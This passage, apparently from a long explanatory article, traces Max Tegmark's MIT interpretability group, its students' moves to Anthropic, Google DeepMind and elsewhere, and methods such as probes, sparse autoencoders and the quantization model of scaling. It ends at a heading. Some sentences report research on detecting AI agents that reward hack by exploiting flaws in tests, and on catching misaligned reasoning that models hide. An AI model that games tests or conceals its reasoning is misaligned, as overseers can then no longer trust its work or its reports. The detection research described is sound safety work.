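# From Max Tegmark's MIT group to company interpretability and alignment teams: people, methods and the role of universities

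## The MIT group and the ideas its students learned

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), leads a research group that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Several people who studied or wrote papers with him now do research at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. They are few, but some hold influential positions. They brought methods from MIT into company research, such as studying networks small enough to solve completely. They also adopted methods invented by others, above all the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal signals into simpler parts.

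The field is mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations and representations inside it. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions. Its numerical settings, called weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. A person can read every weight and still not know why the network gave a particular answer. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 passage in which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

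### From cosmology to neural networks

Tegmark worked mainly on cosmology and quantum information for about 25 years, according to MIT's *Max Tegmark*, and he still takes part in HERA, a radio telescope project that studies the early universe. He now focuses on "the physics of intelligence", which uses techniques from physics to understand both brains and AI.

His publications show how quickly the change happened. The *Tegmark, Max* page of ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers, lists 37 entries from 2017 to 2025, some of them workshop versions of later papers. Six are from 2017 to 2021, and 17 are from 2025. The early entries include a design for recurrent networks and a program that finds formulas in data. Six of the 2025 entries have sparse autoencoders in the title.

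Formula-finding linked the two careers. *AI for physics & physics for AI* (Tegmark, 2020) described work on symbolic regression, the problem of finding a formula that fits a table of numbers. Given masses, distances and forces, for example, a program should find Newton's law of gravitation. The problem is probably intractable in general, but the functions that people care about often have symmetries, which narrow the search. In the abstract for a Harvard lecture the same spring, Tegmark applied the idea to networks themselves and wrote of "transforming black-box neural networks into simpler yet equally powerful AI-systems". A network that predicts the orbits of planets has presumably learned something like a law of motion, and the hope was to extract that law.

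Tegmark also had a safety motive. In his profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, the campaigning organisation he co-founded, he writes that he would trust a superintelligence to be beneficial only if he could prove it, "since no matter how smart it is, it can't do the impossible". Testing could not give the same assurance, because it covers only the cases somebody thought to try.

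The Tegmark AI Safety Group has three aims, in rising order of ambition: to diagnose whether a network is trustworthy, to improve its trustworthiness, and to guarantee it. Diagnosis requires explaining how the network works. For the other two aims, the group works on ways to automatically extract the knowledge a network acquired in training. A guarantee also requires rebuilding that knowledge in a form that a computer can formally verify. For example, if researchers can find the procedure a network uses to add and rewrite it as an ordinary program, they can prove that the program adds every pair of numbers correctly. Writing out what a language model knows is a far larger job. The group also has a side interest in game theory, as a way to give people and companies reasons to use AI for the common good.

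Despite this, the group is small. Its member list consists of Tegmark, four doctoral students (Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud, David Baek and Josh Engels) and one master's student, Subhash Kantamneni. The list is undated but fits 2024 or early 2025, since SCAI's *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025), a profile for a conference in Singapore, still describes Kantamneni as Tegmark's master's student in April 2025. The group has many more co-authors than members. Wes Gurnee, for example, is not on the list but shares four of the catalogue's entries with Tegmark. The number of people the group produced therefore depends on who is counted, and "alumni" here means only those whom Tegmark formally supervised.

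The students also worked with company researchers while they were still at MIT. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had 29 authors, including Michaud and Tegmark from MIT, Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey from Anthropic, and Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda from Google DeepMind. Ideas could pass in either direction before anyone changed jobs, so the use of a method at both MIT and a company is by itself weak evidence that the company got it from MIT.

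### Starting with hydrogen

Tegmark's students often study neural networks the way physicists study atoms, starting with the simplest case. Physicists begin with hydrogen because it has a single electron and its equations can be solved exactly. The students look for the simplest system that shows a puzzling effect, write down a small theory of it, use the theory to predict a number, and test the prediction by measurement.

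Two of the group's best-known projects follow this pattern. In one, Michaud and colleagues assumed that a network learns many separate skills, some needed constantly and others rarely, and used the distribution of these frequencies to predict how fast errors should fall as networks grow. In the other, Liu and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones correctly. They linked the delay to the overall size of the network's weights, which implied that changing the size should change the delay. By adjusting the size of the weights, the group induced grokking in some tasks and reduced it in others.

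The method is attractive because it produces theories with numerical predictions, which can turn out wrong. A remark that some part of a network "seems to deal with" grammar is much harder to refute. The obvious worry is that results from tiny networks may not hold in a large language model, which has learned thousands of things at once from a vast body of text. An effect may appear in a tiny network only because the network is tiny. No general argument settles whether a result carries over, so researchers have to test it in the large model.

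A *toy model* is a small network, or a simplified piece of mathematics, that researchers build so that they can understand it completely. One example is a network that only adds two numbers on a clock face.

### What the numbers inside a network mean

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called the layer's *activation*. A layer with three neurons might produce (0.2, 3.1, −1.4) for the word "Paris". In a large language model, the list has thousands of numbers. The list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

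Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each word or piece of a word, a transformer keeps a running vector called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. For example, if the stream starts at (1, 0) and two layers add (0, 2) and then (−0.5, 1), it ends at (0.5, 3). Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, a late layer can still read what an early layer added.

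A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". It often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If the direction for French is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 1) has a value of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 along it, which means strongly French, while (−1, 0.5) has a value of 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, which means hardly French. Some properties, such as the day of the week, run in a cycle, and the points that represent them can lie on a circle or another curve. Researchers call such a curved set a *feature manifold*.

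How does anyone find the direction? The simplest tool is a *linear probe*, a classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read one property from activations. Take a layer with only two numbers and four statements whose truth the researcher already knows:

| Statement | Activation | 2 × first number − second number |
|---|---|---|
| true | (3, 1) | 5 |
| true | (5, 3) | 7 |
| false | (1, 2) | 0 |
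| false | (3, 4) | 2 |

Neither number alone separates the true statements from the false ones, because both groups include a 3 as the first number and their second numbers overlap. But the true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones average (2, 3). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the direction from false to true, (2, −1), which produces the scores in the last column. The cut-off is 3.5, the score of the point halfway between the averages, (3, 2.5). A new statement with activation (4, 3) scores 5, which is above the cut-off, so the probe classifies it as true.

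Goodfire, a start-up that specialises in interpretability, used this recipe, the difference in means, in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). The company found a direction that accompanies cheating by AI agents, for example when an agent exploits a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. To check what the direction meant, Goodfire looked up which passages of internet text activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to run fast only during the speed test.

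A well-known weakness of probes is that they show whether information is present in a network's activations, but not whether the network uses it. To find out, a researcher has to push the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes.

### More features than room

A model represents millions of things with only thousands of numbers per layer. One proposed explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that overlap. For example, three features can be represented in two dimensions by the evenly spaced directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0), and a reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5 instead of 0. This error is harmless if the network ignores negative readings. When the first two features occur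 together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads at half its true strength. The scheme therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together, such as Welsh poetry and Fortran code.

Researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) to undo the overlap. This second network rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary of directions. It is trained to reconstruct the activation accurately while using few items. With the three spokes as its dictionary, an SAE that received (−1, 1.74) would return "twice the second item, nothing else". A researcher can then collect the texts that switch on an item and guess what it stands for. Unlike a probe, which needs labelled examples of a property chosen in advance, an SAE can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for. But classifiers on raw activations sometimes beat SAE features at detecting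 hallucinations or harmful intent, for reasons that Mark Bissell and Myra Deng of Goodfire discuss in *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a Latent Space podcast interview.

Neither superposition nor the SAE came from Tegmark's group. The first published example of superposition was a circuit in an image model that Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car detector seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI before he joined Goodfire, no longer believes in it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that nothing later in the network uses the combination of car and dog, and says he never saw another such circuit. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

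Other researchers doubt that this changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models. Cammarata himself warns that his percentage depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. The arithmetic of the three spokes holds either way, but researchers dispute how much real networks rely on it. If networks rely on it only a little, then SAEs, on which Tegmark's students spent much of 2024 and 2025, address a smaller problem than the students supposed. Probes would be unaffected, because they need only a readable direction.

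### The companies

Anthropic has separate interpretability and alignment teams. According to Anthropic's *Research*, the interpretability team studies how language models work internally, and the alignment team studies the risks of AI models and ways to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless. The interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of a network's mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift over the past year towards detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not write out and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic science. Most of this work counts as diagnosis on the MIT group's scale of ambition.

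Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels (the doctoral student from Tegmark's member list) and six colleagues announced that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, using experiments to check their progress.

Goodfire is much younger and smaller. It had just over 40 staff when it raised $150 million in 2026, and it sells interpretability tools to other companies as well as doing research. In November 2026 it became one of four outside organisations that assess models and safeguards from inside OpenAI, an arrangement described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

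## Who left, by what route, and where they work now

Two of the five students on Tegmark's member list now work at the larger companies, Subhash Kantamneni at Anthropic and Josh Engels at Google DeepMind. Ziming Liu became an assistant professor in Beijing. Eric Michaud spent a summer at Goodfire and later joined a non-profit institute in California. David Baek's later career is untraced. Wes Gurnee, the co-author who is not on Tegmark's list, led one of Anthropic's main interpretability papers of 2026.

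Three people have documented moves from this group to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and Tegmark may not have formally supervised one of them. That is too few for statistics, but following each person step by step is practical.

### From MIT to Anthropic

Gurnee's first documented work on interpretability was at MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with established AI safety researchers. He was one of 58 fellows in the winter 2022–23 cohort, which spent six weeks online and two months in Berkeley. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, mentored him on a project about extracting concepts from superposition. According to his MATS profile, *Wes Gurnee*, he then finished his doctorate at MIT, working on interpretability with Dimitris Bertsimas, Tegmark and fellows from later MATS cohorts. After that he joined Anthropic's interpretability team.

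MATS says Gurnee worked with Bertsimas and Tegmark. They may have supervised him jointly, or he may have been Bertsimas's student and also written papers with Tegmark. He therefore counts, at most, as a student Tegmark co-supervised.

Gurnee soon had a leading role at Anthropic. He and Jack Lindsey conceived a method for listing the words that a model is disposed to output but has not output, and Gurnee led its later development. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) presented the method.

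Kantamneni has a more formal tie to Tegmark, who advised him as a master's student in electrical engineering and computer science. ML Anthology's *Kantamneni, Subhash* lists five papers from 2023 to 2025, and Tegmark co-wrote all but the earliest, which applies neural networks to nuclear physics. Niklas Nolte, Ouail Kitouni and Mike Williams co-wrote that one, and they had written a paper on grokking with Tegmark the year before, so Kantamneni was probably in touch with people around the group before he wrote anything with Tegmark.

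In April 2025 Kantamneni had a place on a doctoral programme at the University of California, Berkeley, according to SCAI. He was at Anthropic by December, when *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) listed the company as his only affiliation. The following May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) listed him as the corresponding author, with an Anthropic email address. Neither paper mentions Berkeley, and the published record does not show whether he declined the place, postponed it or left soon after starting.

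Kantamneni reportedly works for Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight group. The group is part of the company's Alignment Science team, not its interpretability team. According to MATS's *Samuel Marks*, it aims to oversee AI systems by checking for suspicious thought processes as well as whether their answers look right. The evidence that Kantamneni belongs to the group is good but indirect, because both the December and May papers list employers but not teams. Marks was one of two senior advisers on the December paper and is the last author of the May paper, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher.

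### From MIT to Google DeepMind

Engels was the group's busiest author in 2025. He co-wrote nine of the 17 papers that ML Anthology lists for Tegmark that year, counting one workshop version of a later paper. Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind co-wrote two of the nine, and Nanda co-wrote one of those two. Engels had therefore worked with the company's interpretability researchers before he joined it.

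Joshua Engels is now a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, according to MATS's page *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) He studies post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and tries to find weaknesses in the company's alignment methods. MATS describes him as a former PhD student in Tegmark's group, so it is unclear from that description whether he finished the degree.

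His job title mentions safety and alignment, but he still works closely with the interpretability team. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, lists him first among the three main contributors to a June 2026 paper that the team wrote with others. He also advised projects with Nanda in a recent MATS cohort, and he now has his own MATS stream in London, where he offers each fellow one to two hours of meetings a week.

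Riya Tyagi was one of the fellows he and Nanda advised. The same name appears on a 2025 paper by Baek, Liu and Tegmark. If they are the same person, a junior co-author of the MIT group later trained outside MIT under a former member of the group and a company researcher.

### Those who went elsewhere

Michaud's path is the best documented. He studied mathematics at Berkeley, then did a physics doctorate under Tegmark at MIT from 2021 to 2025. His CV lists a residency at Goodfire in the summer of 2025, where he studied how curved features affect the behaviour of sparse autoencoders as they grow. It also lists a talk that November at Simplex AI Safety and the Astera Institute in Emeryville, California. His website, as archived in January 2026, mentioned no new job.

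Michaud had a job by April, when *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) listed him at Astera, a non-profit research organisation. The paper argues for a theory of how networks learn that would resemble a branch of physics, so he has stayed close to the style of work he learned at MIT. The dates don't show whether the November talk led to the job or Astera was already recruiting him.

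Liu also did his physics doctorate under Tegmark, from 2021 to 2025. He is now an assistant professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to the university's *Ziming Liu*. He co-authored 14 of Tegmark's 37 catalogue entries, more than any other co-author. He designs AI models inspired by physics, uses AI to make scientific discoveries, and studies AI models using scientific methods. His future interests include mechanistic interpretability.

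The two members with a documented physics doctorate are the two who did not go to Anthropic. Kantamneni, who did, studied electrical engineering and computer science.

Baek is the remaining name on the list of the Tegmark AI Safety Group. He shares three catalogue entries with Tegmark, all from 2025.

The group's work also involved junior co-authors beyond its members. Isaac Liao, Vedang Lad, Anish Mudide and Chloe Loughridge worked on a 2024 paper, with Michaud as first author, about turning what a network has learned into ordinary computer code. Ziqian Zhong wrote two papers with Liu and Tegmark in 2023. Tailin Wu and Silviu-Marian Udrescu worked on AI Feynman 2.0, a 2020 program from the group's earlier, formula-finding period. Of these seven, only Udrescu appears on a career page, IAIFI's *Alumni*, which lists former members of an MIT-based institute for AI and physics but gives no employer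 for him. The others' current jobs are untraced, so some may work at AI companies.

Marks, Nolte and Kitouni collaborated with Tegmark but were not his students. Marks wrote a paper with Tegmark on probes for truth, and another with Michaud on circuits inside language models. He was a fellow in MATS's summer 2022 cohort and a postdoctoral researcher under David Bau, whose group is at Northeastern University in Boston, according to *Sam Marks* (MATS). Nolte is now at Meta AI. It is unclear where Kitouni works now.

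| Name | Tie to the group | Route | First post found | Latest post found | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wes Gurnee | Co-supervised at most | MATS, MIT doctorate, hire | Anthropic | Anthropic, interpretability | MATS, undated; Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026 |
| Subhash Kantamneni | Master's student | MIT master's programme, Berkeley offer, hire | Anthropic | Anthropic | Karvonen and colleagues, December 2025; Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026 |
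| Josh Engels | Doctoral student | Papers with DeepMind staff, hire | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, safety and alignment | MATS, undated; Alignment Forum, June 2026 |
| Eric Michaud | Doctoral student | MIT doctorate, residency | Goodfire, summer 2025 | Astera Institute | Michaud, late 2025; Simon and colleagues, April 2026 |
| Ziming Liu | Doctoral student | MIT doctorate | Tsinghua University | Tsinghua University, assistant professor | Tsinghua University, undated |
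| David Baek | Doctoral student | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced | Tegmark AI Safety Group, undated |
| Isaac Liao, Vedang Lad, Anish Mudide, Chloe Loughridge, Ziqian Zhong | Junior co-authors | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced | ML Anthology, papers of 2023–2025 |
| Tailin Wu | Earlier co-author | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced | ML Anthology, papers of 2019–2020 |
| Silviu-Marian Udrescu | Earlier co-author | Not traced | Not traced | No employer given | IAIFI, 2025 or later |
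| Sam Marks | Outside co-author | MATS, postdoctoral post, hire | Postdoctoral post under David Bau | Anthropic, head of Cognitive Oversight | MATS, undated |
| Niklas Nolte | Outside co-author | Not traced | Meta AI | Meta AI | IAIFI, 2025 or later |
| Ouail Kitouni | Outside co-author | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced | ML Anthology, paper of 2022 |

### How the definition changes the count

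Four definitions of the group give four different shares at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each row below adds people to the row above it.

| Who counts | People | At Anthropic or Google DeepMind | Elsewhere | Not traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students on the member list | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Plus Gurnee | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Plus the seven junior and earlier co-authors | 13 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Plus Marks, Nolte and Kitouni | 16 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

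On the strict definition, two in five people (40%) joined one of the two companies. Including Gurnee raises the share to half. Adding the junior and earlier co-authors lowers it to three in 13 (23%), but that is a minimum because eight of the 13 are untraced. If all eight had joined one of the two companies, the share would be 11 in 13 (85%), so the range is too wide to give a useful estimate.

Three of the five people with known jobs went to the two companies, but those five are not a fair sample of the rest, so the count should include the untraced people too. Gurnee, Kantamneni and Engels attract attention because they work at famous companies, which publish papers with their names on them. Somebody who left for a bank or a small start-up is harder to find.

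The strict count is also biased, because the member list dates from a time when companies were hiring interpretability researchers. Wu and Udrescu wrote their catalogued papers with Tegmark in 2019 and 2020, before Anthropic existed. Starting the count with later students will make the group look like a better route into these companies than it was for most of its history. With only five people, one job changes the share by 20 percentage points, so the strict figure would rise from 40% to 60% if Baek turned out to work at Anthropic.

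Michaud's latest post puts him with the non-profits, but he spent a summer at Goodfire. If the strict count included everyone who had ever worked at a company, it would be three in five.

The strict count is the most useful for most purposes because it has a clear rule and only one gap. By that count, at least two of the five formal members of the group in its busiest period went on to Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

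### What each step contributed

Neither the two companies nor the people they hired have published the reasons for the hires. Any judgment about how much each step contributed therefore has to rest on the order of events and on comparisons between people who took different steps.

The case that Tegmark's supervision mattered is strongest for Kantamneni. When Kantamneni joined Anthropic, Tegmark had co-authored four of his five catalogued papers. Most of the public evidence that Kantamneni could do research came from his work in the group, and he had no documented doctorate.

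It is harder to tell what Michaud learned from the group and what interests he brought to it. In the summer of 2020, before he started at MIT, he interned at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. There he tested ways to interpret learned reward functions, the part of an AI system that scores how good an outcome is, and wrote a paper on the work with Adam Gleave and Stuart Russell. A second paper from 2020, with Erik Hoel and Scythia Marrow, used information theory to study the causal structure of neural networks. Tegmark gave him four years, a subject and good collaborators, but Michaud was already interested in what networks learn when he arrived.

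Joint papers with company researchers are a plausible way into a job, since the company sees how someone works over several months, but they predict where the person went in only one of three cases here. Engels wrote with Rajamanoharan and Nanda, then joined their company. Kantamneni was the first author of the paper with Nanda but went to Anthropic. Michaud wrote a paper with Marks, who is now at Anthropic, and went to neither company. Joint papers may still have helped all three become known.

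Michaud may have reached Goodfire by a similar route. He and Goodfire's Tom McGrath both contributed to the review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, and McGrath was one of Michaud's two co-authors on the paper from the residency that summer. But the review had 29 authors, so it is weak evidence that the two had worked together closely.

MATS deserves a large share of the credit for Gurnee's move into interpretability. His cohort there ended a year before his earliest joint paper with Tegmark in the catalogue appeared at a conference in 2024. Nanda introduced him to superposition, or at least supervised his work on it, before Tegmark appears anywhere in the record. MIT deserves credit for giving him time to continue. He was already a doctoral student there, with a supervisor and a salary or stipend, so he could spend the rest of his doctorate on a subject he had worked on for a few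 months at MATS.

Marks also went through MATS before he joined Anthropic, in a cohort of 31 fellows with seven mentors. So two of the four people at the two companies with some tie to Tegmark went through MATS. But MATS does not start with beginners either. Engels asks applicants to his own stream to have led at least one research project, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels*. People usually get that experience at a university. When a fellow later gets a job, MATS and the university can therefore both fairly claim some of the credit.

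A residency is a shorter test. Michaud's at Goodfire produced a workshop paper with McGrath and Liv Gorton. The record shows no permanent job there afterward, but it is not known whether he wanted one, so the residency should not count as a failed application. Such a placement can lead to a job, as Anthropic's own fellowship shows. Kit Fraser-Taliente was a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program when he invented the original version of the method in the May 2026 paper, and he and his colleagues now list him as an Anthropic researcher. Neither Tegmark nor MATS appears in his route to the company.

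These researchers did much of the work they are known for after they were hired. Kantamneni's two papers used Claude models, whose internal activations are available to Anthropic's staff but not to an ordinary master's student. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thank teams across the company for training the models and running the computers. Gurnee's July paper also studied Claude. MIT trained some of the people who did this work, but it should not get credit for all of it.

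Kantamneni gave up, delayed or cut short a doctorate, and Engels may have left his unfinished. If he did, two of the three MIT researchers at these companies left university training early, and the companies hired them anyway.

### Two names among sixteen

An author list gives a rough measure of how much of a company's work involves people from one place. The July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues has 16 authors. Two of them, Gurnee and Kantamneni, have a student tie to Tegmark, which is 12.5%. Under the strict definition, only Kantamneni counts, which is 6.25%.

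Counting everyone who has written a paper with Tegmark would double the share to four in 16, or 25%. It would add Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey, who both contributed to the review by Sharkey and colleagues. But sharing a single, very long author list with Tegmark doesn't make Lindsey a product of his group, so co-authorship is a poor way to define alumni.

Two of the 16 authors have a tie to Tegmark, but their roles were very different. Gurnee, the first author, co-invented the method, worked on its first implementation with Mateusz Piotrowski and helped lead the writing. Kantamneni is listed 13th. Of the two, only Gurnee was therefore central to the project, and counting him as one author in 16 understates his role.

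The choice of paper affects the MIT share just as much. The May 2026 paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has 20 authors, and Tegmark supervised only one of them, Kantamneni, for a share of 5%. Counting Marks, an outside co-author, raises it to 10%. Gurnee appears only in the acknowledgements, for helpful early conversations, as does Asher Parker-Sartori, who wrote a paper with Michaud and Tegmark in 2025. Choosing the July paper because Gurnee led it biases the MIT share upward.

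Even if the count were unbiased, judging whether 5% or 12.5% is a lot would require the same figure for other research groups and the number of people from each who wanted such a job. Two names are enough to show that the tie existed. Contact also continued after people took jobs at rival companies. Engels and Nanda, both at Google DeepMind, gave the Anthropic authors feedback on earlier versions of the July paper.

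### What the others studied

The July paper's other authors whose backgrounds are on record came from a wide range of fields. Lindsey, who supervised the project, earned a doctorate at Columbia University's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, according to MATS's *Jack Lindsey*, and now leads Anthropic's Model Psych team. The team studies how models represent things such as emotions, personas and the awareness of being tested. Batson trained in pure mathematics. He then worked on genomics and computer-aided microscopy at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a biomedical research institute, according to the host of his lecture for *Stanford CS25*, a course on transformers.

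Emmanuel Ameisen moved into interpretability from within Anthropic. In Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, he recalls that he had been working at the company for a while and, like many other people, following the field from outside. Internal transfers are easy to overlook because they don't appear in lists of alumni or fellows.

Including Gurnee and Kantamneni, five of the 16 authors have some documented background. Their backgrounds vary, but five people are too few to show which field supplied the most authors.

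Trenton Bricken, of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, also has a background in neuroscience. He took a doctorate in systems biology at Harvard with a thesis on sparse representations in biological and artificial neural networks. According to MATS's *Trenton Bricken*, he was also a visitor at Berkeley's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience. Sparse representations are the idea behind the sparse autoencoder, and he studied them in a biology programme, with no documented involvement by a physicist from MIT.

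Physicists from outside Tegmark's group have made the same move, and they are the closest comparison for his students. IAIFI, an institute based at MIT, has eight former fellows in physics and AI. Two now work at AI companies, Anna Golubeva as a research scientist at Anthropic and Denis Boyda in the same role at Meta AI. Four have permanent academic or research posts, and two are postdoctoral researchers. This comparison leaves out Tegmark but keeps much of his students' setting, including the seminars and the researchers nearby. Michaud gave talks at IAIFI, in Bau's group and in a Harvard reading group during his doctorate. Some of what looks like Tegmark's influence may therefore come from the research community around him.

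Stefan Heimersheim's documented tie to Tegmark is the review of open problems, to which both contributed. He took a doctorate in astronomy at the University of Cambridge, where he worked on 21-centimetre cosmology, the study of the early universe through radio waves from hydrogen. Tegmark's telescope project, HERA, has the same purpose. According to his profile at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, Heimersheim did interpretability research at Apollo Research, another safety organisation, and then at FAR.AI until February 2026. He is now at Google DeepMind, where Engels also works.

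## Small solvable models: from a theory of scaling to the study of sparse autoencoders

Michaud's summer at Goodfire is the clearest case of an idea moving from the MIT group into company research, because he was the first author of the papers written in both places. At MIT he helped develop a theory of why larger networks make fewer errors, and at Goodfire he and two colleagues applied similar mathematics to sparse autoencoders.

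The theory began with the puzzle of why language models seem to gain some abilities suddenly at a certain size, even though their average *loss* falls smoothly as they get more parameters (weights) or training data. Loss measures a model's errors, and is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next word. The average loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in parameters or data multiplies it by about the same factor.

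In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that the smooth curve is an average over many sudden steps. They assumed that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, each of which it has either learned or not. They called these pieces *quanta*, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum might be a fact or a skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. In their model, the frequencies with which quanta are used follow a power law. Networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and larger networks also learn rarer ones.

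### From frequencies to a power law

Rank the quanta from the most used to the least used. In the theory, the share of predictions that need quantum number k is

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α sets how quickly use falls off, and the constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1. If α = 0.5, the most common quantum is needed for 38% of predictions and the hundredth most common for 0.038%.

Now suppose that each prediction depends on only one quantum. The loss on that prediction is b before the network learns the quantum and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

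L(n) = a + (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

The sum in the last bracket is the share of predictions that need something the network has not learned. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L(n) ≈ L∞ + C·n^−α

where L∞ = a is the loss that would remain after the network had learned everything, and C = (b − a) / (α·ζ(α+1)) is a constant. The rest of the loss, C·n^−α, is called the reducible loss. For α = 0.5, the shares work out as follows:

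| Quanta learned | Predictions that need an unlearned quantum |
|---|---|
| 10 | 23.6% |
| 100 | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% |

Each tenfold increase in quanta cuts the reducible loss to 10^−0.5, or about 32%, of what it was. To turn this into a law about parameters, Michaud and colleagues assumed that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. Ten times the parameters then hold ten times the quanta, and the reducible loss falls by the same factor.

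Adding data reduces the loss more slowly than adding parameters does. If a network needs to see 1,000 examples that use a quantum before it learns it, and α = 0.5, then a training set of about 2,600 examples is enough for the most common quantum, but the hundredth most common requires 2.6 million. The number of quanta learned grows as the amount of data to the power 1/(α+1), so ten times the data gives 4.6 times as many quanta here and cuts the reducible loss to about 46% of its previous value. The scaling exponent of the loss is therefore α/(α+1) for data, or 1/3 in this example, compared with α for parameters. If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the exponent for training steps is also α/(α+1).

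The theory therefore relates the exponent for data to the exponent for parameters. Michaud and colleagues compared this relation with exponents from earlier studies, but found the published results too messy to confirm or contradict it.

### Tests on parity problems and language models

The first experiment used a dataset the team built to fit the theory. Each input was a string of 600 bits. The first 500 indicated which of 500 subtasks to do, and the other 100 were the data. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether the sum of three particular data bits was odd or even. Some subtasks were much more common than others, with frequencies that followed a power law with α = 0.4.

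The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly. This shows that the proposed mechanism can produce a scaling law, but it is weak evidence about language models, because ordinary text was not constructed from 500 separate subtasks.

Even in this favourable setting, the measured exponents differed from the theory's predictions. For training steps the theory predicted 0.29, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. A subtask ten times rarer should have taken ten times as long to learn, but it took only about 6.5 times as long. The exponent for parameters was lower than predicted when α was small and higher when α was large. The exponent for data was higher than predicted when α was small, perhaps because the team stopped training before the networks had learned the rarest subtasks. When they also counted subtasks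 learned later in training, the number grew with data about as predicted.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports the same problem with training steps and offers the Domino model as an alternative. In that model, with some common training algorithms, the time to learn n skills is proportional to n. Ten times the steps then gives ten times the skills, just as ten times the parameters does, so the two exponents are equal. That seems closer to published measurements. But both models predict that extra parameters bring no improvement if the frequency of skill number k is proportional to 1/k, which clearly disagrees with observation.

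Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on real language models using Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. Across the six smaller models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so a model with ten times the parameters had about 83% of the loss. The seventh and largest model did not fit this trend, and they left it out of the measurement. If the theory is right, this exponent implies that the frequencies of the quanta fall with their rank to the power −1.083.

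To check this, the team needed a way to find the quanta. They used gradients, which measure how sensitive the loss on a prediction is to each of the network's weights. Two predictions with similar gradients probably rely on the same parts of the network. The team took 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the smallest Pythia model had predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped them into clusters with similar gradients. Many, but not all, of the clusters made sense. In one, the model was continuing a numerical sequence each time, even though the numbers it had to predict differed.

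The sizes of the clusters fell with a slope of −1.24, against the expected −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory, but it would also be compatible with many others. An uncertainty of 0.2 allows α to be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44, so ten times the parameters could leave 91% of the loss or only 36%. The team also tried the clustering method on the parity problems, where they knew the right answer was −1.4, and got about −1.1. That error is nearly twice the difference between the measured and expected slopes for the language model.

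### The riskiest assumption

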